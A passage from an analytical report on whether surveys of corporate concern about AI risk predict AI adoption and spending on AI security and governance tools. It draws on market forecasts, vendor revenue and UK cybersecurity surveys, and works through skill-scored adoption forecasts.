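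The widest gap is for unintended actions, the risk that a seller of monitoring tools for AI agents would care about most. Some companies may be waiting for better products. In the same survey, 36 per cent of respondents named gaps in responsible AI tools and controls as an obstacle to fully scaling agents, and 28 per cent named immature vendors.

A smaller gap between concern and action does not always mean that companies are doing more. The gap for intellectual property fell by eight points, but six of those points came from a drop in the share of respondents who considered the risk relevant. The gap for privacy narrowed even though slightly fewer organisations were acting on it. A vendor that took either change as a sign of rising sales could be badly wrong.

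Concern and action tended to move together across the 13 risks that McKinsey included in both waves. The correlation between the two changes is 0.83, or 0.58 with the risk of inaccuracy excluded. This supports the view that worry leads companies to act, but a company may start worrying and acting at the same time because it has begun using a new AI system. Most of the changes are also small, and with about 750 respondents in one wave and 500 in the other, chance alone could move a figure by up to about six points.

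The 92 high performers in McKinsey's broader survey work to reduce more AI risks than other organisations do. Tinkoff and colleagues do not report how worried these organisations were, so the survey does not show whether concern explains the difference. The high performers were also more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15 per cent of their technology budget on AI, which gave them more to protect.

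### Policies, roles and incident response

More companies now have formal policies on responsible AI. Stanford HAI reports that the share of respondents whose organisations had none fell from 24 to 11 per cent in a year. The fall is too large to be due to chance.

The evidence on jobs in AI governance is weaker than it looks. Stanford HAI's summary states that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025, and Zweifel-Keegan repeats the figure in *A view from DC*. The underlying chart shows that the share of organisations giving such roles the main responsibility for AI governance rose from 14 to 17 per cent. This three-point rise is small enough to be chance, and the share does not measure how many people hold these jobs.

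The chart is more useful for showing who might approve a purchase. Information security teams were the most common owners of AI governance, at 21 per cent, and the share for risk and compliance teams rose from 13 to 19 per cent. Security teams already buy a lot of software, while compliance teams may prefer to spend on lawyers and audits.

Organisations that had AI incidents became less satisfied with how they handled them. The share rating their response as good or excellent fell from 67 to 42 per cent, while the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Only about 8 per cent of organisations reported any incidents, so these figures come from roughly 60 organisations in the first wave and 40 in the second. The 25-point fall in ratings is only a little larger than the margin of error of about 19 points. If the fall is real, it happened while policies were becoming more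 common. Organisations may have been handling incidents worse or judging themselves more strictly.

In the same survey, 41 per cent of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to invest $25 million or more in RAI, while most of those with under $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million. A forecast of demand therefore depends heavily on which companies buy, since one of the largest can spend more than five smaller ones combined. The survey figures are planned spending, and they include staff and legal services as well as tools.

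### Checking whether AI tools are secure

Many more large organisations now check the AI tools they use. The share of respondents to the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity survey whose organisations assess the security of AI tools rose from 37 per cent in the 2025 edition to 64 per cent in the 2026 edition, according to FM magazine's *AI vulnerabilities emerge as fastest-growing cyber risk*. The 2026 edition had more than 800 respondents, including 500 top executives.

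The Forum describes the change as growing recognition turning into "concrete action". That is plausible, and a 27-point rise is far too big to be chance if the two samples are similar. But an assessment can range from an expensive test by outside specialists to a form that the supplier fills in, and it can end with the company deciding that it needs no further protection.

When the survey asked chief executives for their most significant concern about the security of generative AI, 30 per cent named data leaks, 28 per cent named attackers' growing capabilities, and only 15 per cent named the technical security of AI systems. Heads of security, who are closer to the purchasing decisions, were concentrating on ransomware, supply chain disruption and software vulnerabilities. A company could therefore be very concerned about AI and still spend its money on ordinary defences.

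Checks are much less common among businesses in general. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses, most of them by telephone, between August and December 2025. About 31 per cent were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those, 24 per cent had security practices or processes to manage its risks, 38 per cent planned to introduce some within twelve months, and 31 per cent had no plans to. The businesses that already had them made up about 7 per cent of all businesses.

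If every business carried out its plan and the group stayed the same, the share with AI security practices would rise from 24 to 62 per cent by the end of 2026. A much smaller rise would suggest that companies overestimate the precautions they will take, as McKinsey's respondents overestimated job cuts.

### What companies have spent

Market figures often mix two kinds of product. *AI for security* uses AI to defend a company's computers, for example by spotting an intruder. *Security for AI* protects the AI systems themselves or controls how people use them. Only the second kind counts as safety tooling.

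In January, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on "AI cybersecurity" would rise from $25.9 billion in 2025 to $51.3 billion in 2026. In August, Gartner put 2026 spending on securing AI at $2.8 billion. The January figure is 18 times as large, presumably because most of it is for security software that uses AI. Treating it as demand for AI safeguards would overstate that demand more than tenfold.

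Gartner's August forecast divides part of the $2.8 billion into four categories. AI application security, which protects software built on AI, accounts for $508 million. AI usage control, which limits what staff can do with AI tools, accounts for $433 million and is the fastest growing. Governance platforms account for $275 million. AI gateways, which sit between a company's software and the AI models it uses, account for $251 million.

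Growth in the use of AI could explain most of the growth in spending on securing it, even if companies were no more worried than before. Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI to grow by 83 per cent in 2026, which implies that it was about $1.5 billion in 2025. Gartner also expects spending on AI models and platforms to grow by 63 per cent, from $39 billion to $64 billion. Companies would then spend about $4.40 on securing AI for every $100 they spend on models and platforms, up from about $4.00 the year before. If the ratio stayed the same, spending on securing AI would still rise by almost $1 billion, about three-quarters of the increase that Gartner expects.

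Vendors' accounts are better evidence than market estimates, though few companies report sales of AI safeguards separately. Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that Prisma AIRS, its product for protecting AI applications and agents, passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters of its release. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of current subscriptions, so it can exceed the revenue collected so far. The company called Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in its history.

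Customers are paying for this kind of protection, but it is still a small part of Palo Alto Networks' business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2026* (2026) puts the recurring revenue of the company's newer security products at $9.1 billion, so Prisma AIRS provided about 1 per cent of it. The company added nearly $1 billion of this revenue in the last quarter, roughly ten times Prisma AIRS's total.

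There were also few buyers at first. In *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*, Eberly reports that Prisma AIRS had just over 100 customers two quarters earlier, after its customer count more than tripled in a quarter. By contrast, nearly nine in ten respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey called AI vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk.

Large security companies have also been buying start-ups that make security tools for AI systems. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million. Gartner expects more such deals. The deals are evidence that security companies expect demand, but they are weaker evidence of demand than customers' spending. The buyers may have based their expectations on the same surveys of concern. They may also have wanted the start-ups' engineers, or feared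 that a rival would buy the start-ups first.

### Earlier forecasts and later figures

Full results for 2026 are not in yet, but later estimates allow rough checks on earlier forecasts. Juniper Ventures' model puts the market for AI assurance technology at $276 billion in 2030. If the market had grown towards that figure at a constant rate from 2023, it would have passed $14 billion in 2026, about five times Gartner's current figure of $2.8 billion for securing AI. Juniper's market is broader, so the two figures are not fully comparable. But a $2.8 billion market would have to more than triple every year to reach $276 billion by 2030, and Gartner expects only $7.7 billion in 2028.

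Gartner's figures for AI governance are difficult to compare because they may cover different products. In February, Gartner expected spending of $492 million in 2026, which IT-Online describes as spending on "AI data governance". The August forecast is $275 million for governance platforms, which is 44 per cent lower.

The growth rates also suggest different definitions. Growth from $492 million to just over $1 billion in 2030 works out at about 19 per cent a year, but in August Gartner expected governance platforms to grow by 68 per cent in 2027 alone. An analyst would need Gartner's definitions to tell whether demand had disappointed.

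### Building safeguards or getting them with the model

A company can act on a risk by writing its own software instead of buying a separate product, and AI has made that easier. Thirty-two per cent of respondents to McKinsey's broader survey said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. The share was 41 per cent in technology.

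High performers, the organisations that manage the most AI risks, were also the most likely to build software instead of buying it. Nearly half did so, compared with 31 per cent of other respondents. Companies that manage many AI risks could therefore still buy few safety tools. However, the question covered software of every kind, and a company may be happy to build its own sales dashboard but not its own defence against attackers. In BCG's survey of security chiefs, far more used vendors' AI security tools than built their own, which suggests that many companies still prefer to buy security.

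Model providers also supply safeguards. Their business subscriptions often include content filters, access controls and records of what staff and agents have done. A company that relies on these has acted on its concern, but what it pays appears as spending on AI, and independent vendors of safety tools receive none of it. How much this reduces demand for independent tools depends on how many providers a company uses, because a company with several may want a single tool to control them all.

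Some businesses also have ordinary security software without treating security as a high priority. In the UK survey, 81 per cent of businesses had up-to-date malware protection, but only 72 per cent said cyber security was a high priority for senior managers. Computers commonly come with malware protection already installed, so a business can have it without separately deciding to buy it.

### What ordinary cybersecurity shows

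The UK government has run its Cyber Security Breaches Survey since 2016. It asks businesses both how much security matters to them and what they do about it, which makes it a useful precedent for surveys of AI risk.

| Latest results | All businesses | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority for senior managers | 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Carried out a risk assessment in the past year | 30% | 62% | 72% |
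| Has a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Gave staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Uses an outside security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% |
| Considers security to a large extent when buying software | 22% | 54% | 69% |

Fifty-two per cent of businesses took at least one of the survey's listed steps to identify risks, such as testing staff with fake phishing emails or using monitoring tools. At least 58 per cent of businesses that considered security a high priority did not do a risk assessment. The share is that low only if every business that did one also considered security a high priority. All large businesses were concerned, but 28 per cent did not do a risk assessment.

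Large businesses are less likely than medium-sized ones to use an outside security provider, probably because they have their own specialists. The same could happen with AI. The customers with the most money would then be most able to do without a vendor's services, though they might still buy software for their specialists.

Concern has also not reliably predicted changes in behaviour from year to year. The share of businesses that called security a high priority was about the same as the year before, but the share requiring two-factor authentication rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Among small businesses, the share doing risk assessments fell from 48 to 41 per cent, without a significant change in the priority they gave security. Among charities, the share calling security a high priority fell from 68 to 60 per cent and fewer trained their staff, but their use of technical controls stayed much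 the same.

One reason for the gap between worry and action may be that most attacks do little damage. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. A small business can sincerely call security a priority and still decide that a £5,000 tool isn't worth buying. AI incidents could be more expensive, in which case companies would spend more on safety tools than the cybersecurity record suggests.

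Companies can also put other needs ahead of employees' worries. An employee of a medium-sized retail or wholesale business told the survey team that the company had adopted a new customer database that did not support multi-factor authentication, even though the employee had pointed this out beforehand. This employee might count in a concern survey as a worried respondent at a company that needs better security.

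### Laws, customers, insurers and incidents

Companies can buy safeguards for reasons that have little to do with how worried they are. In the example at the start of this section, 4,000 of the 10,000 firms were unconcerned. If customers' contracts required 5 per cent of those firms to buy the same tools, that would add 200 buyers and $20 million to the original demand of $30 million, compared with the $7 million added by the rise in concern from 60 to 74 per cent.

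Contract terms seem to have this effect in British cybersecurity. The share of large businesses that require their suppliers to hold a security certificate rose from 21 to 41 per cent in a year. Over the same period, the share of small businesses with Cyber Essentials, a government-endorsed certificate for basic security, rose from 5 to 12 per cent. One small technology firm was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". The timing does not prove that customers caused the rise, because some firms also wanted cheaper insurance or a way to find weaknesses.

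The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) tracks these influences over time. It covers medium-sized and large businesses and high-income charities, and includes many of the same organisations each year.

| Businesses whose security actions each group influenced a great deal or a fair amount | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside IT or security consultants | 47% | 60% |
| Insurers | 26% | 43% |
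| Customers | 21% | 36% |
| Regulators | 21% | 36% |
| Auditors | 19% | 30% |

Every group's reported influence rose. Businesses may have faced more pressure, or respondents may have become more willing to credit others with influence. Consultants, who often sell the remedies they recommend, were the most influential group throughout.

The same survey provides some of the best evidence on what organisations do after an incident. Because organisations answer it more than once, researchers could compare those that had suffered a harmful incident with those that had not. Organisations were more likely to start meeting all five technical standards behind Cyber Essentials after a harmful incident, but showed no clear change after minor ones. Organisations with no incidents were about as likely to drop good security practices as to adopt them.

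News of attacks on other companies had a weaker effect. Some managers used it to win funding, but others checked their systems, decided they were secure enough and changed nothing. This suggests that worry about a company's own harmful incident is much more likely to change its behaviour than worry about the news. A survey that counts both as "concern" would not show the difference. But the comparison is not an experiment, and companies that suffer harmful incidents may have had weaker security to begin with, leaving them more room to improve.

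Insurers can push companies towards safeguards by making them a condition of cover. A British charity told the breaches survey that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. Insurers have also begun to exclude some AI losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company that loses its cover has to bear the losses itself, so a tool that prevents incidents becomes more valuable. But the exclusion only gives companies a reason to buy such tools if they notice it, and many firms already misjudge what their policies cover.

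The effect of laws on spending is especially hard to separate from the effect of concern. In McKinsey's trust survey, only 12 per cent of organisations said that none of the listed laws and standards had influenced their decisions on responsible AI, down from 17 per cent a year earlier. That group is too small to show what concern would do alone. Stanford HAI reports that 60 per cent cited the EU's data protection law and 43 per cent its AI Act. Some cited voluntary standards, such as an international one for managing AI systems (36 per cent). Laws can also cause concern, since 63 per cent of respondents considered regulatory compliance a relevant risk of AI.

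None of the AI surveys separates these causes, but a study of suppliers might. If a large bank began to require AI security checks from its suppliers, researchers could compare those suppliers' spending on safety tools with that of similar firms that supply other banks. If the bank's unconcerned suppliers spent as much as its worried ones, the contract requirement would predict sales of safety tools better than concern does.

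## How to use these surveys in a forecast

A survey answer can predict one outcome well and another badly, so a forecaster should first decide exactly what to predict and which published figure to judge the forecast by. In Benaich's comparison, 55.9 per cent of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for AI in September 2026, and nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use that spring. The Census Bureau's figure for September was 23.8 per cent. A forecast that "half of companies will use AI by next summer" has therefore already come true by the first two measures, but the Census Bureau's figure would have to more than double.

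### Choosing the outcome

| Outcome | What could settle it | Most useful survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | BTOS use question | BTOS plan question |
| Share of workers using AI | Surveys of workers | How many staff the company plans to give access |
| Depth of use | Hours of use, tokens or spending per employee | Which tasks the company plans to move to AI |
| Agents with authority to act | Records of what agents may do | Which actions need no human approval |
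| Spending on safety tools | Vendors' revenue or companies' invoices | Approved budgets and signed contracts |

The BTOS plan question suits the first outcome because the Census Bureau later asks the same businesses whether they use AI. It gives little information about the share of workers who use AI. A company with 5,000 employees counts as a user once its 50-person marketing team starts using a chatbot, and the count doesn't change when the other 4,950 employees get accounts.

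The share of firms using AI is an even poorer guide to how much people use it. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms used AI and more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg 2026) relays OpenAI's figure that employees at companies with ChatGPT enterprise accounts save 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is at least three hours a week, twice as long as the executives spend using AI. Both figures may be right, since neither executives nor companies that buy enterprise accounts are typical, but a forecaster could not have derived either from the 69 per cent.

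Forecasts about agents need survey data on what the agents are permitted to do. A shop counts as an AI user whether its agent drafts refunds or pays them, but the agent has authority to act only if it can pay them. The survey team could ask for the largest payment an agent may make without approval.

In a forecast of spending on safety tools, the share of worried firms is only one of the five terms in the demand formula. The forecaster also has to define the market in advance, because estimates of its size vary widely.

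### Scoring companies' plans

In late 2025 about 18 per cent of US businesses used AI, and their plans pointed to 20 to 22 per cent six months later, when use reached about 21 per cent. A *skill score* expresses how much better the plans did than a simple baseline forecast, such as no change:

skill = 1 − (method's squared error ÷ baseline's squared error)

A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. The baseline here, the no-change forecast, missed by three points. Plans of 22 per cent missed by one point, so their score is 1 − 1²/3² ≈ 0.89. Plans of 20 per cent missed by one point in the other direction, so they get the same score.

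The score depends heavily on the baseline. Continuing the old trend would have given 20 per cent, which also missed by one point, so against that baseline the plans score zero. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits a slightly steeper trend of 4.4 points a year to the last part of the old series. Adding half a year's growth at that rate gives 20.2 per cent, which would have been closer than the plans.

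The score also depends on which outcome is used. The six survey rounds from mid-April to the end of June average 20.5 per cent in Kent Applied's tabulation. If that average is the outcome, plans of 22 per cent score 0.64 instead of 0.89 relative to a forecast of no change.

One case proves little, and an earlier one gave the opposite result. According to Fortune, 5.4 per cent of businesses used AI in February 2024, and the bureau's survey pointed to 6.6 per cent by early autumn. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs* gives a rate of 5.9 per cent for the third quarter. The forecast based on businesses' plans therefore missed by 0.7 points and a forecast of no change missed by 0.5, for a skill score of −0.96. If the true rate was 5.7 per cent, as Allen's growth figures imply, the score falls to −8. Scores become this extreme when the no-change baseline is almost exactly right, so a forecaster with several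 cases should add up each method's squared errors across all of them before dividing the plans' total by the baseline's.

Goldman Sachs's AI Adoption Tracker supplies two more cases. In the first, just under 19 per cent of businesses used AI in March 2026 and 22.3 per cent expected to within six months. In the second, which ends with the latest reading, AI use was 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted half a year earlier. The forecasts in the trend column below add the rise over roughly the previous half-year to the starting level, or add two points where the 2025 rewording hides that rise.

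| Start | Using AI | Plans | Trend | Result | Skill of plans against no change | Skill of plans against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 7.1% | 5.9% | −0.96 | 0.66 |
| Late 2025 | 18% | 22% | 20% | 21% | 0.89 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 18.9% | 22.3% | 20.9% | 23.8% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| May 2026 | 19.5% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Adding up the errors from all four cases gives the plans a score of 0.86 against a no-change forecast and 0.58 against a trend forecast. That is encouraging, but the last three cases overlap and come from the same burst of growth, so they are closer to one test than to three. The 2024 case barely affects the total because AI use was so low that every forecast missed by only a few points. Nobody knows yet how well businesses' plans would predict a slowdown.

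### A forecast for spring 2027

In the latest reading, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of businesses used AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, adds that "another 28.2%" expect to use it within six months. The two figures can't be added together, because the plan question also covers businesses that already use AI. Businesses as a group therefore expect a rise of about three points.

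A forecast of no change gives a rate of 25 per cent, and one based on the plans gives 28.2 per cent. A third forecast extends the trend. The rate averaged 24.1 per cent over the latest six rounds, up from 19.2 per cent over the six rounds half a year earlier. Adding the same 4.9 points to the current rate gives about 30 per cent, while increasing it by the same proportion gives about 31 per cent.

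Businesses underestimated their future use in both of the most recent cases, by 1.5 and 2.3 points, which is a reason to forecast above their plans. A reason to forecast below the trend is that Lichtenberg reports slower growth among businesses with fewer than ten employees, which count heavily in the firm-weighted rate. A reasonable forecast is 29 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance that the result falls between 26 and 32. The range is a judgement, because four past cases are too few to calculate one.

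The figure to check is the average national rate for the three two-week periods ending on 18 April, 2 May and 16 May 2027. An average is safer than a single round because the rate dropped from 18.9 to 17.5 per cent between late January and early February 2026 and then recovered. If the Census Bureau keeps to the Thursday release timetable that Willison describes, it will publish the last of the three on 3 June 2027. If the average is below 28.6 per cent, the plans alone will have been closer to it than the adjusted forecast was, and if it is below 27 per cent, so will a forecast of no change.

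A new questionnaire could invalidate the test. The October switch to "Super Intelligence" hardly changed the rate, but the 2025 rewording changed it by more than the error most forecasts would have had. If the bureau rewords the question again before May, the fair thing to do is cancel the forecast, unless the bureau also asks some businesses the old version so that analysts can compare the two.

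### Adding a concern variable

Concern deserves a place in the forecast if it explains errors that plans and trend leave behind. One simple version is:

forecast = w × plans + (1 − w) × trend + k × change in concern

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and k is the number of points by which the forecast of AI use changes for each one-point rise in concern. If concern slows adoption, k should be negative. The forecaster estimates w and k from earlier rounds, then tests the formula on later ones. Testing it on the same rounds would overstate its accuracy, because an extra variable nearly always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it.

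Suppose forecasts that leave out the survey measure of concern have an average squared error of 4, and adding the measure reduces it to 3.6. The skill score for the addition is 0.10. The typical miss, the square root of that error, falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 points, so the forecaster might reasonably leave the measure out.

This test requires the same concern question, with the same scale and cut-off, over many rounds. A quarterly survey allows only two non-overlapping six-month forecasts a year, so twenty of them would take a decade. The respondents also have to be similar from round to round, and similar to the companies that the outcome data covers. That data has to come from a separate source, so that respondents' exaggerations don't affect both the concern and outcome measures.

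The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) has much of the right content, including barriers, trust and safety, spending on AI and planned investment. However, it is still far too new to provide a long series. The other main candidates each fall short in some way as well.

| Candidate | In its favour | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
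| Conference Board, AI as a top risk | Quarterly | Only about 140 respondents per round, and unclear question format |
| McKinsey trust survey, relevance of each risk | Same risks in two waves | Two waves, and respondents report both the worry and the action |
| Eurostat, privacy as a barrier | Large official samples | Covers only companies that considered AI and do not use it |
| BTOS supplement, privacy as a barrier | Large sample, and the bureau tracks later use | Two rounds with different wording, and AI users do not answer |
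| UK AI adoption research | Barriers, trust and spending in one survey | Too few rounds |

No series meets all the requirements, so for now the best value for k is zero. A rough check on the Conference Board's figures supports this. The share of chief executives naming AI as a top risk rose from 53 to 60 per cent between autumn 2025 and February 2026. Lowering a forecast of AI use at large companies in response would have made it worse, because Willison's figures show that use rising from around 30 per cent in February to around 40 per cent in October. This is true even if use would have risen faster without the worry.

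Published data would support a better test across industries. The Census Bureau has released downloadable results from its second AI supplement, broken down by industry. A researcher could check whether the sectors where non-users most often cited privacy in the winter of 2025–26 later fell short of their own plans to use AI. Comparing each sector with its own plans would account for banks always having been more likely to adopt AI than restaurants. With about 20 sectors, though, the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.44, positive or negative, to be distinguishable from chance.

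### How existing forecasts treat adoption surveys

Goldman's tracker comes closest to the method above. Goldman economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs treat the BTOS figure for planned AI use as a prediction and report how far actual use has departed from it. They set this beside other measures, such as investment in AI hardware and layoffs that companies blame on AI. The results Lichtenberg relays include no measure of how worried companies are.

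Axios' *AI is not to blame for labor market woes (yet)* (2025) reports that Goldman also asked 100 of its investment bankers about their clients, and that 37 per cent of those companies were using AI when the Census figure was 10 per cent. Companies that hire investment bankers are mostly large, and the answers came from the bankers rather than the companies themselves. The 37 per cent may be useful to an investor in large companies, but it would be a bad starting point for a forecast of the BTOS figure.

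Expert panels mostly forecast what happens after adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI business or policy and 38 people with excellent forecasting records. They predicted economic growth, productivity and labour force participation in 2030 and 2050. The headline outcomes do not include the share of businesses using AI, but the economists considered adoption when forecasting growth. They gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 and still expected growth to stay near its historical trend, partly because they thought AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers had.

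Adoption surveys could test that argument long before 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the working paper on the same survey, finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. The institute could ask the same experts to forecast the BTOS rate a year ahead. If some of their disagreement is about how quickly companies will adopt AI, experts who expect large economic effects should give higher numbers. If they don't, the disagreement is about something else, perhaps how much AI raises output where companies already use it.

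The institute also surveys a panel of experts repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A forecaster who collects only experts' single best guesses will miss about half of that variation, and should ask each expert for a range.

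Prediction platforms, which score people on the accuracy of their forecasts, do not appear to have an established question that is resolved using BTOS data. The survey would suit one because it produces a new official number every two weeks. The forecasting question would have to specify the exact survey rounds, the survey answer that counts, and what happens if the bureau changes the wording or misses a release. In 2025, a government shutdown interrupted the series just as the bureau was changing the survey question.

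### Better questions

A survey can connect a planned action to a particular cause. In May 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked Texas executives whose firms were affected by tariffs whether they planned to use more automation or AI in response to higher tariffs (*Special Questions*, 2025). About 11 per cent answered "definitely", 15 per cent "probably" and 52 per cent no, while 22 per cent did not know. The question has no deadline, and a firm that would have bought AI anyway could answer yes. It is still more useful for forecasting AI use than a question about how much tariffs worry executives.

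A similar question about AI risk would cover decisions that companies have already made: "In the past six months, did your company delay, restrict or cancel an AI project because of a specific risk? Which risk?" The survey team should also ask how many projects the company had planned. Suppose a company planned to run ten projects for a full year, but a security review delayed two of them by three months each and stopped another before it started. The company lost 18 of its 120 planned project-months, or 15 per cent. An average of such figures across companies would measure how far worry about risk slows AI deployment, which the percentage of respondents who say they are concerned cannot do.

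The answers would still need checking. Security is a more respectable reason for cancelling a project than poor planning, so managers may blame it too often. Asking when the decision was made and who made it would discourage vague answers. A second person at the same company could confirm some of the answers.

To forecast safety spending, a survey team should ask finance chiefs how much their company has approved for AI security and governance tools this financial year, and how much of that is under contract. The contracted amount matters because approved money can go unspent, but a signed contract usually leads to payment. The question should exclude staff, training and in-house software so that the total can be compared with vendors' sales.

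If companies have no budget yet, the team can describe one product, such as a tool that monitors an AI agent and can stop it, and offer it to each company at a price chosen at random from several. Suppose 30 in 100 companies accept at $50,000 a year, 18 at $100,000 and 6 at $200,000. Yearly sales per 100 companies would be $1.5 million, $1.8 million and $1.2 million, so the middle price would bring in the most. Accepting a hypothetical offer commits no money, so the team should return a year later and count the purchases. If only 6 of the 18 companies that accepted at $100,000 had bought such a tool, the next forecast should use a third of the stated demand.

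Surveying the same companies again would also improve the evidence on whether worry slows adoption. The Census Bureau could add one question about concern to a regular BTOS round, ask it of both users and non-users of AI, and check their answers on AI use 24 weeks later. Suppose that 20 per cent of unworried non-users adopt AI in that time, compared with 15 per cent of worried non-users of similar size, sector and plans. Researchers would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A survey of 140 chief executives is far too small, but the BTOS receives about 20,000 responses in every round.
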